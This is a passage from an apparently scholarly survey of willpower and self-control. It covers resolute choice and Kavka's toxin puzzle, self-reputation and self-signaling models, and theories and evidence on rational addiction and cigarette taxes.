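McClennen defends resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. In McClennen's view, she can therefore intend to drink the toxin, and she should drink it. He argues that the alternatives are wasteful. Suppose the agent choosing between the 60 and the 100 can bind herself to wait, three days before the 60 is due, but only with a device that reduces the 100 to 90. She would use it, because the 90 is then worth 18 to her and the 60 is worth 15. If she could rely on herself to wait, she would keep the full 100, which would be worth 20 to her three days ahead, and 50 instead of 45 when the 60 is due. Her earlier and later selves therefore both prefer resolution to the device. But when the 60 is due,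 she can still take it, and she values it more than the 100, which is worth only 50 to her at that point.

Gauthier tests an intention by its benefits when the time comes to act. In his view, it is never rational to carry out an intention if doing so will leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A failed threat does not. If a country threatens nuclear retaliation and its enemy attacks anyway, retaliating may leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat. (Kavka's puzzle grew out of his earlier work on deterrence.)

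Both answers face the objection that, by the afternoon, the person can keep the million and stay well by not drinking. Her life would go best if she formed the intention and then did not act on it. McClennen and Gauthier can reply that someone who reasons this way will never get the million. This is a reason to be a certain kind of person at midnight, but critics deny that it is a reason to drink in the afternoon. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises how both philosophers connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it.

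Ainslie thinks the person has a reason to drink, because the credibility of her will is at stake. If she takes the money and then backs out, she will find it harder to believe her own resolutions, including ones she needs for dieting or work. If that loss would be worse than a day's illness, she should drink. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can form the intention.

This answer adds a payoff that Kavka tried to exclude. He conceded that a promise to oneself would help "those strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from one, but stipulated that the person in his puzzle is not like that. Ainslie in effect claims that everyone is a little like that, and he may be right. But Kavka was asking about someone who has a strong reason to intend something and no good reason to do it. If her credibility is worth more than a day's health, she has a good reason to drink and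 there is no puzzle, although the puzzle returns if she will forget the episode by the next evening.

Ainslie's account of exceptions also creates a problem for him here. Nobody expects a second offer from an eccentric billionaire, so backing out would be poor evidence about whether she will keep to her diet. She could foresee this excuse at midnight, and the scanner would then find no intention to drink. To prevent that, she would have to make her confidence in her other resolutions depend on drinking the toxin. She probably could not do this just by deciding to, since that confidence is a belief.

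His answer is more convincing for similar everyday cases. Someone may enjoy a free weekend because she has resolved to work through the next one. When the next weekend arrives, she has already had the benefit of her resolution. But if she breaks it, she will find it harder to relax the next time she makes such a resolution.

### Refusing to reconsider

Bratman's theory treats the pianist and the toxin drinker differently. According to Holton, Bratman adds two conditions for rationally keeping a resolution: you will be glad when the plan is complete if you keep it, and you will regret not keeping it if you don't. The pianist meets both conditions, but the toxin drinker meets neither, since she will be glad if she has kept the money and avoided the illness.

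*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) discusses a similar diner, who has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine so that he can work afterwards. Bratman argues that people need fairly stable plans to coordinate their lives over time and with others, so there is a presumption in favour of sticking to a policy. But a person's present judgement normally overrides that presumption, and sticking to the policy regardless would be "policy worship." Anticipated regret can deprive the present judgement of its usual authority, because a person who makes plans normally identifies with how she will see things later.

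Bratman's other argument is about which attitudes represent where a person stands. The diner's preference for a second glass concerns only this evening, while his policy organises his thoughts and actions over many evenings, so Bratman thinks the policy better represents where the diner stands. The same reasoning would favour a miser's rule over his brief wish to buy a friend dinner. Bratman could accept that result, since he is asking what is rational given a person's attitudes, not whether those attitudes are good.

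Regret is not always a useful guide to whether it is rational to persist with an intention. Holton imagines a man, Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara. He vows undying commitment to whichever woman he is with, and both lose trust in him. It would clearly be rational for him to persist with one of them. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret failing to persist, and if he is discontented, he will have regrets whether he persists or not. He doesn't meet Bratman's conditions in either case.

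According to Holton, people often form resolutions to overcome inclinations they expect to have later, and willpower is the effort of not reconsidering those resolutions. At dinner, the pianist's judgement shifts as well as his appetite, so if he reconsiders, he will probably decide to drink the wine. Refusing to reconsider is close to what Ainslie calls suppression.

Holton has to explain how someone can rationally form such a resolution while knowing that he will judge differently at dinner. He distinguishes two principles. The first forbids forming an intention that you believe you should reconsider and revise when the time comes. The second is stricter and forbids forming an intention that you believe you should revise if you reconsidered it, whether or not you should reconsider. The pianist's resolution breaks only the second principle if it is reasonable for him not to reconsider.

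Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, points out that this leaves the pianist defenceless once he reopens the question. Holton agrees that it would then be rational for him to change his mind. Gold also finds it odd to call keeping the question closed rational when the pianist can easily guess the answer. As soon as he remembers resolving not to drink wine, he can infer that he probably now thinks he should drink it.

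### Free riders and teams

Elster compared weak will with free riding in *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem* (1985). A free rider enjoys a public good, such as clean air, without helping to provide it. One cigarette does a smoker's lungs almost no harm, so each momentary self can smoke and leave staying healthy to the others. If they all do this, the later ones inherit diseased lungs. The comparison is imperfect because polluters can harm one another, whereas smoking harms only later selves.

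Gold's solution comes from team reasoning, a theory economists and philosophers developed to explain cooperation in groups. In ordinary game theory, each player asks what she should do, given what the others will do. A team reasoner asks what the group should do and then does her part. A momentary self can likewise ask what would be best for the whole person over time.

In Gold's example, someone wants one biscuit with her coffee but knows that after eating it she will want another. Beforehand and afterwards, she prefers one biscuit to none and none to two. Just after the first biscuit, she prefers two to one and one to none. By backward induction, she should not eat any, although at every moment she prefers one biscuit to none. If she reasons as a team after the first biscuit, she can stop there, because one is best for her as a whole.

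Team reasoning is different from caring equally about all one's selves. Suppose a student has four free evenings before an exam and must study on three of them to pass. Each evening of study takes 2 units of welfare from that evening's self, and passing gives 3 units to each of the four selves. If she expects to waste the other evenings, studying tonight would lose 2 units and achieve nothing, so even a self who cares equally about all four has no reason to study. A team reasoner starts from the best plan, which is to study on three evenings, for a loss of 6 units and a gain of 12. She studies tonight if tonight is part of that plan.

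Not every later self will reason this way, so Gold adopts a version of the theory in which a self allows for the chance that others won't cooperate. In this version, an intention is a plan left in memory for any later self who identifies with the whole person. Remembering the plan may also encourage her to identify in that way. Unlike Holton's pianist, she can reconsider and still have a reason to refuse.

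The theory doesn't explain why someone tempted by a second biscuit ought to identify with the whole person. Gold argues that reasoning about means and ends can't settle this, because a person's ends depend on whether she is thinking as a momentary self or as a person with a past and a future. Gold makes the same objection to resolute choice, which assumes that the longer view has priority. In her account, eating the second biscuit is also rational for someone who thinks only as a momentary self, so any duty to resist must have some other basis.

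Ainslie's account and Gold's make different predictions about a final temptation. At dinner before his last performance, the pianist has no later dinners that his choice could affect. Ainslie's recursive self-prediction gives him little reason to refuse the wine unless he thinks his other resolutions depend on it. But if he identifies with himself as a whole, as Gold proposes, he can refuse it as he would on any other night, because he still has to perform after dinner.

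## Does willpower rest on protecting one's opinion of oneself?

Ainslie's account assumes that a lapse today makes later lapses more likely, but he doesn't explain exactly why it should. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) suggest that a person doesn't know how strong his will is, so he judges it from what he remembers doing. If he gives in today, he may decide tomorrow that there is no point in trying. He therefore resists partly to protect his self-reputation, which is what he believes about his own willpower.

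### Two evenings

Suppose someone has two free evenings to work on a difficult project. Each evening he decides whether to start. If he starts, he later feels a strong urge to stop, and he either perseveres or gives up. The outcomes are worth:

- Watching television instead: 4, enjoyed immediately
- Starting and giving up: 6, enjoyed later
- Starting and persevering: 13, enjoyed later, minus 4 for the discomfort of resisting the urge

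When he decides whether to start, the immediate pleasure of television counts double, so it counts as 8. If he is strong-willed, the discomfort counts as 4 when the urge comes, and he prefers persevering (13 − 4 = 9) to giving up (6). If he is weak-willed, the discomfort also counts double, so persevering is worth only 5 (13 − 8) and he gives up. Bénabou and Tirole's model doesn't specify these amounts, but they satisfy its conditions.

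A person finds out how strong his will is only when he feels the urge. The next day he remembers whether he persevered, but not how the urge felt. This assumption is essential, because if he could recall the feeling, he would learn nothing from his conduct. Bénabou and Tirole support it with studies of painful medical procedures, in which patients' ratings at the time differ systematically from their later ratings. People also have a motive to remember themselves as strong, and a feeling is easier to misremember than an act.

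On the second evening he has no later choices to protect, so he will give up if he is weak. If p is his confidence that he is strong, he starts only if:

9p + 6(1 − p) ≥ 8

This requires p to be at least 2/3. On the first evening he would like his later self to start whatever p is, because even giving up halfway is worth 6 and television is worth only 4. So he has a reason to keep his later self confident.

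### Learning from his own conduct

Suppose he begins with a confidence of one half. Strong-willed people always persevere on the first evening, and weak-willed people persevere with probability q. By Bayes' rule, his confidence after persevering is:

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5q) = 1/(1 + q)

If q is one half, his confidence rises to 2/3. After a lapse it falls to zero, because only weak-willed people lapse.

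The model also determines q. On the first evening, persevering is worth 5 to a weak-willed person and giving up is worth 6, so he loses 1 by persevering. But he gains 2 if persevering persuades him to start on the second evening. If weak-willed people always persevered, persevering would not be evidence of strength. His confidence would stay at one half and he wouldn't start on the second evening, so he would have no reason to persevere on the first. If weak-willed people never persevered, persevering would prove he was strong, and he would give up 1 to gain 2. The only equilibrium is in between, where weak-willed people persevere half the time (q = 1/2). His confidence after persevering is then 2/3, which makes him indifferent between starting and watching television on the second evening. He starts half the time, so the expected gain from persevering equals the loss of 1.

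Now suppose he remembers a lapse only with probability m, and otherwise thinks he persevered. He knows he has this tendency and allows for it. If he recalls no lapse, his confidence is:

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5[q + (1 − q)(1 − m)])

With q at one half and m at 0.8, this is 0.625, which is too low for him to start. A clean memory can restore his confidence to 2/3 only if weak-willed people persevere less often, which makes persevering better evidence of strength. The table gives the equilibrium for different values of m.

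| Chance of remembering a lapse | Chance that a weak-willed person perseveres on the first evening | Chance of starting on the second evening if he recalls no lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 67% | 25% | 75% |

If he forgets at least half of his lapses, a weak-willed person never perseveres.

A person who has lapsed would rather forget it, which raises the question of why anyone would keep an honest diary. Bénabou and Tirole answer that he doesn't have to record the lapse. If it takes little effort to write down a success and more to invent one, people will write only when they succeed, so he can later infer from a blank page that he lapsed.

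### When rules fail

In this example, someone whose confidence starts at 2/3 or more always perseveres on the first evening, even if he is weak-willed, because he has enough confidence to be worth protecting. Someone who starts below about 27% doesn't try on either evening, so he never finds out whether he is strong.

Outside control can also prevent him from learning about himself. Suppose his confidence is one half and a parent forces him to persevere on the first evening. He gets the full 9 but learns nothing, so he watches television on the second evening, for a total of 13. If the parent had left him alone, his total would have averaged 13.75. Bénabou and Tirole find that such control helps people with low confidence, harms those with moderate confidence and makes no difference to those with high confidence.

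Excuses complicate the inference. In a second version of the model, some evenings are harder than others, and the person may not reliably remember which kind he faced. A strong-willed person always perseveres on an easy evening, and a weak-willed person always gives up on a hard one. A strong-willed person on a hard evening and a weak-willed person on an easy one could each either persevere or give up, which gives four possible rules.

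| Rule | Strong-willed person, hard evening | Weak-willed person, easy evening |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives up | Gives up |
| Flexible | Gives up | Perseveres |
| Bright-line | Perseveres | Perseveres |
| Compulsive | Perseveres | Gives up |

A flexible rule is often best, but it works only if a person can later tell his real excuses from invented ones. If people can always claim that the evening was hard, a weak-willed person restrains himself less, and a strong-willed person may become more rigid because his later self will no longer believe his real excuses. Bénabou and Tirole present this as a new, testable prediction.

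Rigidity can go beyond what is good for him. Suppose that hard evenings are rare and resisting the urge on one costs 8 instead of 4. Persevering is then worth 13 − 8 = 5 even to a strong-willed person, so he would do better to give up and get 6. But if his later self will take any lapse as proof of weakness, giving up would mean an evening of television worth 4 the next day instead of work worth nearly 9, so he perseveres. Bénabou and Tirole explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia this way. Such people are afraid of caring too little about the future, though they may look as if they care too much. They might be better off if they could forget their lapses altogether.

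Some evidence suggests that people know their rules are too strict. In experiments Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson published in 2002, about a quarter of people chose a luxury, such as a massage, over a cash prize worth at least as much. They explained that they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on something like the rent. When the alternative to cash was credit towards groceries, 92% took the cash. These results support the claim that rules can be too strict, but not that self-reputation enforces them.

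### Acting to get good news

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a good opinion of oneself is useful only because it affects later choices. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, suggest that people also enjoy it for its own sake. They point out that a single salad doesn't make anyone slim, so a dieter who chooses it must be getting something else. In their model:

Total utility = outcome utility + w × (self-image after the act − self-image before it)

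Outcome utility covers everything the act brings about, now or later. Self-image is the average value the person places on the dispositions he might have, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. The weight w measures how much he cares about his self-image. The change in self-image can be large even when little is at stake, because someone who steals a dollar from a collection plate learns that he is a thief just as surely as if he had taken everything.

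Prelec and Bodner give the example of Tom, who is tempted by a casual sexual encounter. His temptation is the sum of a lasting inclination and the attraction of this occasion, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He can't separate the two by introspection, and he would be ashamed of a strong inclination. Suppose the practical disadvantages of the encounter amount to 2/3 and w is 1. If Tom didn't care what his choice revealed, he would go ahead whenever the temptation was above 2/3, which is 78% of the time.

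The effect of shame depends on how he interprets his own restraint. He may treat it as if he had considered only the practical consequences, or he may discount it because he knows that he abstained partly to think well of himself. The table applies the model to each case.

| Tom's attitude | Goes ahead | Estimated inclination if he abstains | Estimated inclination if he goes ahead | Average estimate |
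|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care what he learns | 78% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Cares, and discounts his restraint | 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Cares, and takes his restraint at face value | 48% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The true average inclination is 0.5, so Tom thinks too well of himself if he takes his restraint at face value, as Prelec and Bodner think most people do. If he discounts his restraint, he can't improve his self-image on average, but he still abstains more often because going ahead would damage it.

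Discounting one's own good behavior as evidence of virtue can also lead to perfectionism. Once a person thinks anyone would behave moderately well to impress himself, only better behavior counts as evidence, which encourages rules containing "always" or "never". Eventually even good behavior doesn't convince him that he is virtuous, though a single lapse is strong evidence that he isn't. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, where washing doesn't convince the person that his hands are clean but not washing convinces him that they are dirty. Quattrone and Tversky made a similar point about Calvinists, as the Stanford University News Service reported. A Calvinist who believes God has already chosen whom to save may take one sin as proof that he is not among them, whereas a Catholic can weigh it against his good deeds or confess it.

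The model can explain preference reversals without hyperbolic discounting. Someone who resolves to abstain next month feels virtuous immediately, while the sacrifice is distant and counts for less. When the day comes, the sacrifice counts in full and he may change his mind. Bodner found a similar pattern in charitable pledges that took effect only if the charity called on the donor. People who considered themselves insufficiently altruistic were relatively more generous when the charity was unlikely to call on them.

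Prelec and Bodner acknowledge that their model leaves out effort and inner conflict, since Tom adds up his pleasures and chooses the option with the highest total. Concern for self-image can also work against a person's long-term interests. For example, someone may avoid a dating service because joining would mean admitting that he has failed to find a partner in the usual way.

### Do people do this?

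*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports the best-known evidence, a cold-water experiment with 38 students. Each student held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. In between, some heard that tolerating the cold longer after exercise was a sign of long life expectancy, and others heard the opposite. Each group's tolerance shifted in the direction it had heard was linked to a longer life. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, exercise alone can't explain the result.

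Most of the students denied having tried to influence the test, and the few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis. Exploring Your Mind, a popular psychology site, reports that 29 of the 38 denied it and that 60% of those 29 believed they had a healthy heart. This fits Prelec and Bodner's distinction, because the students who recognised their motive discounted the evidence while many of the others accepted it. The comparison is weak, though, because so few students admitted trying to influence the test.

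Later experiments explored this denial. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when their tolerance supposedly predicted the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) used four dot-tracking experiments to test whether people need some imprecision in their situation to deceive themselves this way. If they do, a clear personal rule should make self-deception harder, as Ainslie expects of bright lines.

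None of these experiments involved resisting something pleasant. Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch came closer in five studies of consumer choice. According to Yale Daily News' *SOM research points to benefits of temptation* (2012), people were more satisfied with a virtuous choice when a tempting alternative had been available. But Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is worse off with a burger on the menu, because she has to resist it. Both effects could be real, since resisting can be unpleasant at the time and satisfying afterwards. However, PR Newswire's *Resisting temptation has its psychological rewards, new research finds* attributes part of the satisfaction to showing others one's self-control, which is a different motive. Feeling pleased with one choice also doesn't show that a person will restrain himself the next time.

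In Bénabou and Tirole's model, remembering past restraint increases a person's confidence and makes further restraint more likely, but other evidence suggests that it may make restraint less likely. *Indulgence as self-reward for prior shopping restraint* (Mukhopadhyay and Johar, 2009) found in four experiments that reminding people of an impulse purchase they had resisted led them to reward themselves at the next opportunity. Bénabou and Tirole could reply that these shoppers had no rule at stake, but their model would then need an independent way to tell when a person has one. *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice* (2017) also reports an exception to the common view that people infer their preferences from what they freely choose.

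Bénabou and Tirole themselves wrote that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation enforces rules. The closest evidence they found was Kirby and Guastello's experiment on bundling, but the figures they give weaken it as evidence about precedent. The experimenters first found, for each student, a pair of sums where the student preferred the smaller one immediately to the larger one later. When students heard that the same choice would come up four more times, 33% switched to the larger sum, though some may have switched only because people's answers vary from day to day. When the experimenters also suggested that the first choice would predict the rest, 46% switched, but this difference could easily be chance. When one choice settled the whole series, 84% switched.

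Large preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, have mostly tested whether self-control runs out. In exploratory tests within the 36-laboratory depletion project, Vohs (2021) found no sign that the results depended on people's beliefs about willpower, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether a remembered lapse weakens later restraint. In Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's more relevant experiment, participants revised their predictions after the first occasion in light of their own conduct, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but they hadn't foreseen how much they would learn from it. This supports the assumption that people learn about themselves from what they do. It is less favourable to the idea that they restrain themselves to protect their self-reputation, because that requires them to foresee what they will learn.

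### Would a lapse matter to someone who knew himself?

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, present bias creates the temptation, but a lapse matters as a precedent only because the person is unsure how strong his will is and learns about it from the lapse. In Ainslie's account, he could know his discount curve exactly and still be unsure what he will do, because his later choices depend on what his later selves expect of one another. If he lapses, he stands to lose the value of the whole series of larger, later rewards, which a hyperbolic discounter prefers to a series of small immediate ones.

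Bénabou and Tirole's version has a theoretical advantage. They point out that if the person knows his own willpower, a model of endlessly repeated choices has infinitely many equilibria, and his later selves could agree to forgive a lapse. In their own model, a lapse reveals something about his willpower, and later selves can't erase that knowledge by agreeing to start again, unless they forget it.

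But experience should make a lapse less informative. Suppose a firm person keeps a rule 98% of the time and a lax one 50% of the time, and someone begins with no idea which he is. After he keeps the rule twenty times in a row, the odds that he is firm are about 700,000 to 1. One lapse reduces them to about 28,000 to 1, so it should hardly worry him. Prelec and Bodner noticed this problem and assumed that people forget their earlier choices. They defend the assumption by observing that one bad lecture can shake a lecturer with a long record of good ones.

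The two explanations make different predictions about people who are sure that their will is weak. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, such a person has no reputation to protect, so he won't restrain himself to protect one. In Ainslie's account, he can still keep a rule if the series of choices is long enough and he believes that today's choice will affect the later ones. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous describe themselves as powerless over alcohol, and many abstain for years, but they also have the support of meetings and sponsors, so their abstinence doesn't settle the question. A better test would be to measure people's impatience, convince a random half of the most impatient that the measurement was accurate, and then observe whether people in each half keep private resolutions. If self-reputation enforces the resolutions, the convinced half should give up sooner than the other half and learn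 nothing new from a lapse. If Ainslie is right, many of the convinced half should still keep their resolutions, and a lapse should still make the next one more likely.

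## Is addiction a rational plan or a breakdown of self-control?

The economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that a smoker who says she wants to quit and then lights another cigarette need not be in conflict with herself. In their model, an addict has stable preferences, discounts the future exponentially, and foresees what the drug will do to her. She uses it because that is the best plan available to her. They claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational in this sense.

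### How past use affects present use

Becker and Murphy treat a person's past consumption as a stock that grows with each use and wears off over time. A larger stock leaves a smoker worse off for any given amount of smoking, which is a form of tolerance. It also leads her to smoke more, which psychologists call reinforcement. Both effects can occur together because her choice depends on how much better off she is with a cigarette than without one. A heavy smoker may feel worse than a non-smoker whether or not she has a cigarette, but she finds it much harder to go without one.

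The smoker weighs the pleasure of a cigarette against its full price, which is the shop price plus the money value of the harm to her later wellbeing and earnings. As the effects of her past smoking build up, cigarettes appeal to her more, but each one also does more harm. She is potentially addicted only if the appeal grows faster than the full price. This is more likely if she cares little about the future or if the effects of past smoking wear off quickly.

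In a strong addiction, small departures from a certain level of use grow over time. Suppose half of a smoker's stock of past smoking wears off each month, so that next month's stock is half the sum of this month's stock and this month's smoking, and her best plan is to smoke 30 packs less than 1.5 times her stock. With a stock of 60, she smokes 60 packs and the stock stays the same. With a stock of 64, she smokes 66 packs, the stock rises to 65, and she smokes more the next month. With a stock of 56, she smokes 54 packs, the stock falls to 55, and she eventually quits.

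Becker and Murphy call 60 an unstable steady state. Above it, smoking increases until reinforcement weakens, then settles at a high level. They use this to explain why people tend to use cigarettes and cocaine either heavily or hardly at all.

A temporary event can therefore have a permanent effect. If the smoker with a stock of 56 smokes 12 extra packs during a stressful month, her stock rises to 61 and she keeps smoking after the stress ends. Becker and Murphy also use this idea to answer the objection that real addicts are miserable. They argue that people may become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without the drug.

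The theory also explains why people often end strong addictions by quitting all at once. When reinforcement is very strong, smoking today is worthwhile only as part of a plan to continue. Once a smoker plans to stop, she has little reason to smoke even today, so a small price increase can take her from heavy smoking to none. She accepts severe discomfort for a larger long-term gain. If she tries to quit and fails, she may still be looking for a less painful method. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't.

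Even binges can be part of a consistent plan. Overeating increases a person's appetite, but it also increases her weight, which makes further eating less attractive. If the appetite builds up and fades faster than the weight, she may alternate between overeating and dieting without changing her preferences.

### Prices that have not changed yet

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that people will use less of an addictive good today if they learn that its price will rise later. Suppose a non-smoker is deciding whether to smoke this month and next. A month of smoking gives her pleasure worth 3 more than the price, but causes later harm worth 4. If she smoked the month before, the pleasure is worth another 4. Smoking for one month would leave her 1 worse off, but smoking for both would leave her 2 better off, because she would gain 3 in the second month.

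Now the government announces a tax that will cost her 2.5 in the second month. Smoking for both months would leave her 0.5 worse off, so she doesn't smoke this month, even though the current price hasn't changed. Someone who ignored the future would smoke this month with or without the tax.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested this prediction in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, using yearly cigarette sales per person in American states from 1955 to 1985. Their results tended to support it. In the 1990 working paper, they estimated that a permanent 10% price rise reduces smoking by 4% at first and 7.5% in the long run. A rise lasting only one period reduces smoking by 3% in that period, 1.5% in the next and about 0.7% in the one before, and this small earlier reduction is the evidence of foresight.

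The same method also produces evidence of foresight that is hard to believe. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied it to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be rationally addictive. Their simulations showed that such false results are likely when consumption is similar from one year to the next, or when demand causes even a little of the variation in prices. Economists have since found that, under a simpler statistical model, milk no longer appears rationally addictive but there is still evidence of foresight for cigarettes. The milk result is therefore a stronger objection to the original test than to the theory.

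Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, raised another problem with the cigarette study. Smokers could rarely have known about price rises a year ahead, since states had passed only 8 of 160 tax increases that early. Gruber and Köszegi instead examined the months after a state had passed a tax increase but before it took effect. Cigarette sales rose in those months because people stocked up. When California was about to raise its tax from 10 to 35 cents a pack, monthly sales jumped from 6.68 to 8.71 packs per person and then fell to about 6.

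Gruber and Köszegi used birth records to measure smoking rather than buying. Since 1989, these records had included how much each mother smoked. A tax that would raise the price by 10% reduced smoking by about 1.8% before it took effect. The drop remained when they allowed for existing trends in each state. This is much better evidence of foresight than the yearly sales, although new mothers are not typical smokers.

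Smokers also responded to news about distant harm. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that health information following the 1964 Surgeon General's report had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34% after eleven years. Smoking rates among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third over the same period, though the harm to them was decades away. But Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others.

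### Foresight without consistency

Someone can look ahead and still disagree with her later selves. Gruber and Köszegi kept Becker and Murphy's stock of past use but replaced exponential discounting with beta–delta discounting. Suppose the non-smoker in the two-month example has a β of 0.9 and a δ of 1. Before the announcement, smoking for both months is worth 3 − 0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.1 to her. Afterwards it is worth 3 − 0.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.15, so she too abstains before the price rises. If smoking falls between a tax's announcement and its start, that can show that smokers aren't completely myopic, but they may still be time inconsistent.

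Gruber and Köszegi found other signs of inconsistency. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were still smoking after five years, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. A rational addict can be wrong about her future, but the theory doesn't explain why so many would be wrong in the same direction.

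Many smokers also try to make smoking less attractive to themselves. In one study, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. Like the Philippine smokers' deposit contracts, this only punishes smoking, whereas a quitting aid reduces the discomfort of abstaining and would appeal to a time-consistent smoker as well.

The two models imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers are rational, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people. If smokers are inconsistent, it should also consider the harm they do to their own later selves, which Gruber and Köszegi call "internalities". They estimated that each pack costs a smoker $30.45 in lost life, based on dying 6.1 years early. A smoker with a monthly β of 0.9 underweights this cost by a tenth, or about $3.05.

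The best tax in their model is lower than $3.05, because a sophisticated smoker already cuts down a little to restrain her later selves. If 60% of her stock of past smoking wears off each month and each pack left in it leads her to smoke 0.7 packs more, the best tax is $1.70. Gruber and Köszegi got different amounts with other plausible values, but concluded that the tax should be at least about a dollar a pack higher than for rational smokers. The average American cigarette tax was then 65 cents.

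Their figure depends heavily on β, which they assumed rather than measured. With a β of 0.97, the estimate for cash payments in the Berkeley experiment, the same formula gives about 50 cents instead of $1.70. They also judged the smoker's welfare by her long-run preferences, although a small tax can be justified without that standard. Each self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less than she would have chosen, and gains more because her later selves smoke less. If the government returns the revenue, all of her selves benefit.

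In 2005, Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for this benefit by comparing how happy Americans and Canadians said they were under different cigarette taxes. People whose characteristics made them likely to smoke reported being happier when taxes were higher. A tax shouldn't benefit rational smokers, because it only makes their chosen plan more expensive. The result is consistent with the tax helping people who want to smoke less to do so. However, "likely to smoke" is a rough measure that includes people who never smoked.

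Gruber and Köszegi acknowledged that they hadn't proved smokers are time inconsistent. They had hoped to estimate β from smokers' responses to price changes at different distances in the future, but their data were too imprecise.

### Limits on phones

In 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published an experiment designed to separate habit from self-control. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their phone use. They offered a random group $50 for each hour people cut from their average daily use of social media, browsers and YouTube over three weeks. They also let a random group set daily time limits for themselves.

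The payments reduced use by nearly an hour a day, and people continued to use these apps less after the payments ended. This is the reinforcement that Becker and Murphy describe, in reverse. But people who knew the payments were coming cut down only a little beforehand, which suggests they paid little attention to how habits form.

Although nobody paid participants to set the time limits, the limits reduced use by about 16%. Participants also tended to underestimate their future use. Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model of habit and temptation, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That percentage depends on the model, but the experiment showed directly that people were willing to restrict themselves. The estimate also implies that more than two thirds of use would remain without self-control problems, so heavy use alone is not evidence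 of a breakdown.

### Relapse as a failed bargain

Present bias explains why someone takes a drug when it is close, but most people who feel temptation don't become addicts. In *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, Ainslie (2013) argues that addiction requires both a temporary preference for the drug and a repeated failure to stop oneself from acting on it. He compares the craving to the itch of eczema, which a person can't choose to stop, although scratching is voluntary.

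Relapse after detoxification shows why the second part matters. Weeks without a drug reduce the stock in Becker and Murphy's model, so an addict whose stock has fallen below the threshold should find it easier to stay off the drug. New stress could lead her to use again, or she might have planned to resume once a smaller dose was enough. But neither possibility explains why she would have paid beforehand to prevent the relapse.

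In Ainslie's account, detoxification doesn't restore an addict's belief in her own resolutions. After many failures, she may no longer believe any promise she makes to herself, a state Ainslie compares to bankruptcy. Abstaining today then gives her little reason to expect future sobriety, so she has little to lose by using the drug.

This also explains binges differently. A drinker who has broken her rule has nothing left to protect that day, so she drinks until she is sick and then abstains for as long as she can. Unlike Becker and Murphy's overeater, she did not want the binge when she was sober.

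Ainslie cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank punch with or without alcohol and could not tell which they had been given. Believing they had drunk alcohol increased their craving, but the alcohol itself did not. This counts against a purely chemical explanation of why one drink leads to another. It is weaker evidence for bargaining, because the volunteers, like the dieters given milkshakes, had not chosen to lapse. The belief that alcohol was on its way to the brain might also have caused craving directly.

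Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to stay sober one day at a time fits the bargaining account better. An alcoholic who has broken many lifelong vows can't credibly make another, but she may believe she can abstain until tomorrow. Keeping that promise gives her some evidence that she will keep the next one. Ainslie thinks harsher punishment often fails because it doesn't repair her relationship with her future selves. He does see a role for medicines that reduce craving and for modest rewards that are immediate and reliable.

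"Bankruptcy" could become another name for relapse unless researchers can measure it beforehand. They could ask people leaving detoxification how likely they are to stay sober, but those with low confidence might simply know that their cravings are strong. In a better test, researchers would change people's confidence without changing their cravings and then observe who relapsed.

### Cues and habits

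In 2004, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered an alternative explanation that doesn't require hyperbolic discounting or bargaining. In their model, a person normally decides in a "cold" mode, in which she considers the consequences. Cues such as the sight of a bar can put her into a "hot" mode, in which she uses the drug regardless of her real preferences. Past use makes this switch more likely. While in the cold mode, she can foresee the danger and avoid the bar or enter treatment.

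The model explains why people relapse after long abstinence and why they want restrictions, without assuming that two sets of preferences conflict. Using the drug in the hot mode is a mistake by the person's own standards. The implications for taxes differ from Gruber and Köszegi's. A tax may discourage use in the cold mode, but in the hot mode it mainly takes money from someone who will use the drug anyway. Treatment and fewer cues may help that person more.

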